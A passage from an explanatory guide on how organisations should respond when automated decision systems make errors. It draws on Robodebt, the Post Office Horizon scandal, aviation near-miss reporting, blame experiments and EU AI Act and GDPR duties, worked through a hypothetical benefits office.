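Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would be unlawful without new legislation. People who received debt notices complained, and some won at a tribunal, which ruled that averages could not prove a debt. The government did not apply those rulings to everyone else. It also did not appeal against them, though an appeal could have produced a binding public judgment. It stopped relying on averages only in late 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. By then it had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful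 debts against over 400,000 people.

An organisation needs to check an automated system's output against its rule, and also the rule against the law. Robodebt's output followed its rule, so the first check would have found nothing wrong. When an appeal succeeds, the organisation should apply the outcome to everyone in the same position.

### Receiving complaints as evidence

The two failures suggest that an organisation should treat complaints as evidence, stop or limit the system, find everyone affected, correct the errors and compensate people, tell them plainly what happened, and publish the cause. The benefits office can do this even without a scandal. Its test with planted errors suggested that about 110 wrong decisions a month get past its alerts and caseworkers, or about 330 among 30,000 decisions over three months. If these divide in the same way as the system's original errors, the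 office has wrongly refused 198 people and overpaid 132.

It may be that very few of the 198 people the benefits office wrongly refused will complain. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the families of deceased patients against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny necessary care and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The company denies wrongdoing. If 1% of the 198 appealed, the benefits office would hear from two people in three months, so a low number of complaints is not evidence that few decisions are wrong.

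Most complaints may also be mistaken, which makes them easy to dismiss. Each month about 66 wrong refusals and 920 correct ones stand after review, so about one refusal in 15 is wrong. If people with wrong refusals were five times as likely to complain as people with correct ones, about one complaint in four would be justified. A complaint would then be better evidence of an error than an alert at the loose threshold, where only 14% of alerts are real.

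Staff should record the suspected cause of each complaint as well as its outcome, so that they can check whether other people have reported the same problem. If the office normally receives two complaints a month about misread payslips, eight or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in 900 months.

The office should also investigate what happened, since it holds the records. *The struggle against perceived negligence*, a study based on interviews with patients harmed in Norwegian hospitals, found that it was largely up to the patients to prove that something had gone wrong. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of earlier research, reports that patients want to be able to object when an AI uses flawed data, and to have its conclusions corrected.

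### Stopping or limiting the system

For most faults, the office should take only the affected claims away from the system rather than switch it off, because caseworkers make more errors when they decide every claim by hand. If the office can't tell which claims the fault affects, it can hold all refusals until someone has checked them. But it has to stop using an unlawful method, however accurate that method is.

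An organisation can also limit a system by restricting what people do with its output. The Post Office, for example, could have kept using Horizon for daily accounts but refused to prosecute anyone on its figures alone.

Before the supplier repairs the fault, the office should save the faulty version, its logs and the documents it processed. Without them, nobody can rerun old claims to see which ones the fault affected.

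### Finding everyone affected

The office could recheck all 30,000 decisions, but it will find errors faster if it starts where they are most common:

| Where the office looks | Files | Hours at ten minutes each | Wrong decisions there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that caseworkers dismissed | 618 | 103 | 90 |
| Refusals that still stand | about 2,900 | about 480 | 198 |
| Every decision | 30,000 | 5,000 | 330 |

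The dismissed alerts include some refusals, so the first two searches overlap. Doing both would take under 600 hours and reach all 198 people who wrongly went without money.

If the office knows the cause, it can search for the files it could have affected instead. Suppose 200 claims a month include payslips with a yearly total. Checking all 600 from the three months takes 100 hours, but may miss the same fault in other documents, so the office should also check a random sample of the remaining 29,400 files. Even if a sample of 300 contained no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or nearly 300 wrong decisions, so the office shouldn't announce on that evidence that the problem is over.

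The search should also cover other organisations that used the wrong output. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 postmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes complaints in July 2026 that the department was still slow to review those cases. Similarly, if the benefits office shares its income figures with a housing department, correcting only its own file may leave someone with the wrong rent subsidy.

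### Correcting, compensating and telling people

A person wrongly refused in the first of the three months has missed three payments by the end, and someone refused in the last month has missed one. With 66 people wrongly refused each month, the office owes 396 monthly payments. It can work these out from its own records and pay them without asking anyone to apply. People should have to claim only for losses that the records don't show, such as bank charges or the cost of an eviction.

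Horizon's victims had a much harder time getting compensation. In 2019 the Post Office settled with 555 postmasters for £57.75 million, but most of the money went to legal costs and the firms that had funded the case. Hyde (2026) describes the later compensation process as slow and adversarial in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*. The inquiry had to recommend that ministers explain what they meant by "full and fair" redress. It proposed that claimants receive what a civil court would award, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025).

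Total payments to 9,100 people had passed £1.2 billion by the time the Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*. The statement set a deadline of 31 January 2026 for new applications to one scheme. A deadline can help an organisation finish its work, but it is unfair to people who haven't heard that the machine was wrong. The benefits office should contact everyone it has found to be affected before it sets a deadline.

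In the case of the misread payslip, the office refused the claim on 5 March and found the error on 2 April. Once a caseworker has confirmed the error, the letter to the claimant could be:

> We were wrong to refuse your claim on 5 March. Our system recorded your monthly income as 1,900, but your payslip shows 950. We are sorry. We have approved your claim, and on 10 April we will pay everything you have missed. You don't need to apply. If the refusal cost you anything else, such as late fees or rent arrears, please tell us. We would also like to hear how the mistake affected you. You can call the caseworker named below.

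Inviting the affected person to reply matters. Two of the Norwegian patients received an apology and an explanation but found them noncommittal because nobody asked about their experiences.

The organisation should be more cautious with overpayments. If the system overpaid 132 people, automatic debt letters would rely on the same doubtful records. A person should confirm each overpayment, and the letter should explain the calculation and how to dispute it. Whether to reclaim the money depends on the law and on whether the claimant could have known about the error.

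Finally, the office should publish what went wrong, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, how the office found them, what it has changed and what it doesn't yet know. This matters because other offices may use the same software, and claimants who have moved may learn of the error only from the news. The office should also follow up on the changes it promised. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a public dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations, which the government last updated in October.

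### Near misses and reports without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

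The United flight was a near miss, an error that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of such events. The space agency NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned. The FAA generally won't fine pilots or suspend their licences over a violation they report within ten days, as long as it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.

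Each month, caseworkers at the benefits office correct about 90 wrong decisions before the letters go out. Many of these near misses probably have the same causes as the 110 wrong decisions that get through, but nobody else learns from them if the caseworker just overturns the decision and opens the next file. If caseworkers spent two minutes on each recording what was wrong and how they noticed, it would take the whole office about three hours a month.

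A staff member who later realises that she signed a wrong refusal has good reason to keep quiet if she expects a reprimand. The office could promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, while still punishing anyone who falsifies a record or hides a known error. The number of reports can't measure the error rate, since it may rise simply because staff feel safer reporting.

### Blaming the nearest person

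In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. The postmasters are an even clearer case. They couldn't inspect or repair Horizon, but they lost their savings and sometimes their freedom because of its errors.

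A caseworker at the benefits office could easily end up in the same position. Each month, a caseworker reviews about 12 wrong decisions that carry alerts. At a catch rate of 75%, she has only about a 3% chance of catching them all, so nearly every caseworker approves at least one wrong decision a month. If a newspaper reported one of these, the office could truthfully say that a named employee had approved it. But dismissing her would not reduce the number of errors, because her replacement would have the same files to review.

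Elish's argument could also excuse real carelessness. One way to check for carelessness is to give the same file, and the usual time to review it, to five colleagues who don't know how the case turned out. If most of them miss the error too, the office should change the alert, the workload or the system. If all five catch it, the caseworker may need training or a private conversation.

People can also blame the machine unfairly. Respondents in *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey in Wales, worried that clinicians and the government might blame AI for their own mistakes. Saying "the algorithm made an error" leaves out the people who decided to buy it, skipped testing it or failed to read complaints about it.

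### How the public reacts to the institution

Blaming the machine may not protect an organisation's reputation. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 75% of the parents and carers who answered agreed that a hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results from AI it used without human supervision.

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Choi, Kim and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, 299 people, nearly all in Britain, considered a case of hospital harm involving AI alone, a doctor alone or both. They rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action.

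People held the hospital most responsible when AI acted alone (an average rating of 5.80), less when AI and a doctor acted together (5.10), and least when a doctor acted alone (4.67). The highest and lowest averages differ by about 0.7 standard deviations. Complaints and legal action followed the same order.

The second experiment had 602 participants and compared three ways of combining a doctor with AI. In autonomous collaboration, the AI did the main work and the doctor had a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the AI produced an output and the doctor reviewed it or built on it. In interactive collaboration, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's input. The average ratings were:

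| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Compared with AI alone, only interactive collaboration clearly reduced how responsible people held the hospital and how likely they were to complain. Its effect on legal action could be due to chance. Caseworkers at the benefits office work sequentially, reviewing what the system has already decided, so the public may give the office little credit for having them.

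People in these experiments were reacting to invented cases, and those who say they would sue often don't. The participants also all knew whether AI was involved, so the experiments don't show what happens when a hospital admits an error or hides one.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports a suggestion that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is sound advice only if the process really is collaborative. An organisation that exaggerates how much its staff contributed to a decision will mislead the people it harmed and shift blame towards employees who had little say.

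### Liability, cost and reputation

Managers who keep quiet about an error often have understandable reasons. A lawyer may warn that an admission will become evidence in court. Finding and paying 198 people takes money from this year's budget, while a lawsuit might never come. Public trust may also be low already. In a US survey, 65.8% of adults had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, according to the University of Michigan's *Adults don’t trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*.

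Hiding Horizon's errors cost the Post Office more in the end. But successful cover-ups don't become public scandals, so the known cases can't show how often concealment saves money, and Horizon doesn't prove, as is often claimed, that hiding errors generally costs more. If very few of the people an organisation harms ever find out, telling all of them could well increase the number of claims. The main reason to tell the 198 people is what the office owes them.

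Evidence from medicine suggests that admitting errors may cost less than many managers might expect. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation in the early 2000s. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. Compensation and legal costs also fell. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period.

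Apologies without such a programme may not have the same benefit. Many American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not reduce lawsuits against surgeons and increased them against other doctors. An apology may alert patients to an error without compensating them for it. Michigan's hospitals combined the admission with an investigation and an offer, as the benefits office's letter does.

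### Legal duties in the European Union

Some organisations will have less choice about reporting errors once the EU's AI Act fully applies. The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. In the example, the supplier is the "provider", which develops or supplies the system, and the benefits office is the "deployer", which uses it.

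Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk and keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum would cover the office's three-month search but would have been far too short for Horizon.

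Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One misread payslip probably wouldn't qualify, but a fault that systematically refused disabled claimants might. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to the system. The outer limits in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* are 15 days in general, ten for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

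The provider's time limit for reporting an incident can start when the deployer becomes aware of it, so a complaint left unread for ten days could use up two-thirds of that time. Under draft guidance, deployers should tell the provider within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

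In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The delay became law in July 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). These dates now apply:

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
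| Article 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties start | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

It is doubtful whether any provider has to report incidents under Article 73 before December 2027, because the delay covers Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. Organisations already have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

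But the benefits office can't wait until 2030, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. National law can also authorise such decisions if it protects people's rights. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

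The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, but a draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Having a person sign each decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22's restriction. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If caseworkers sign the system's refusals without reading the files, a court could treat those refusals as automated too.
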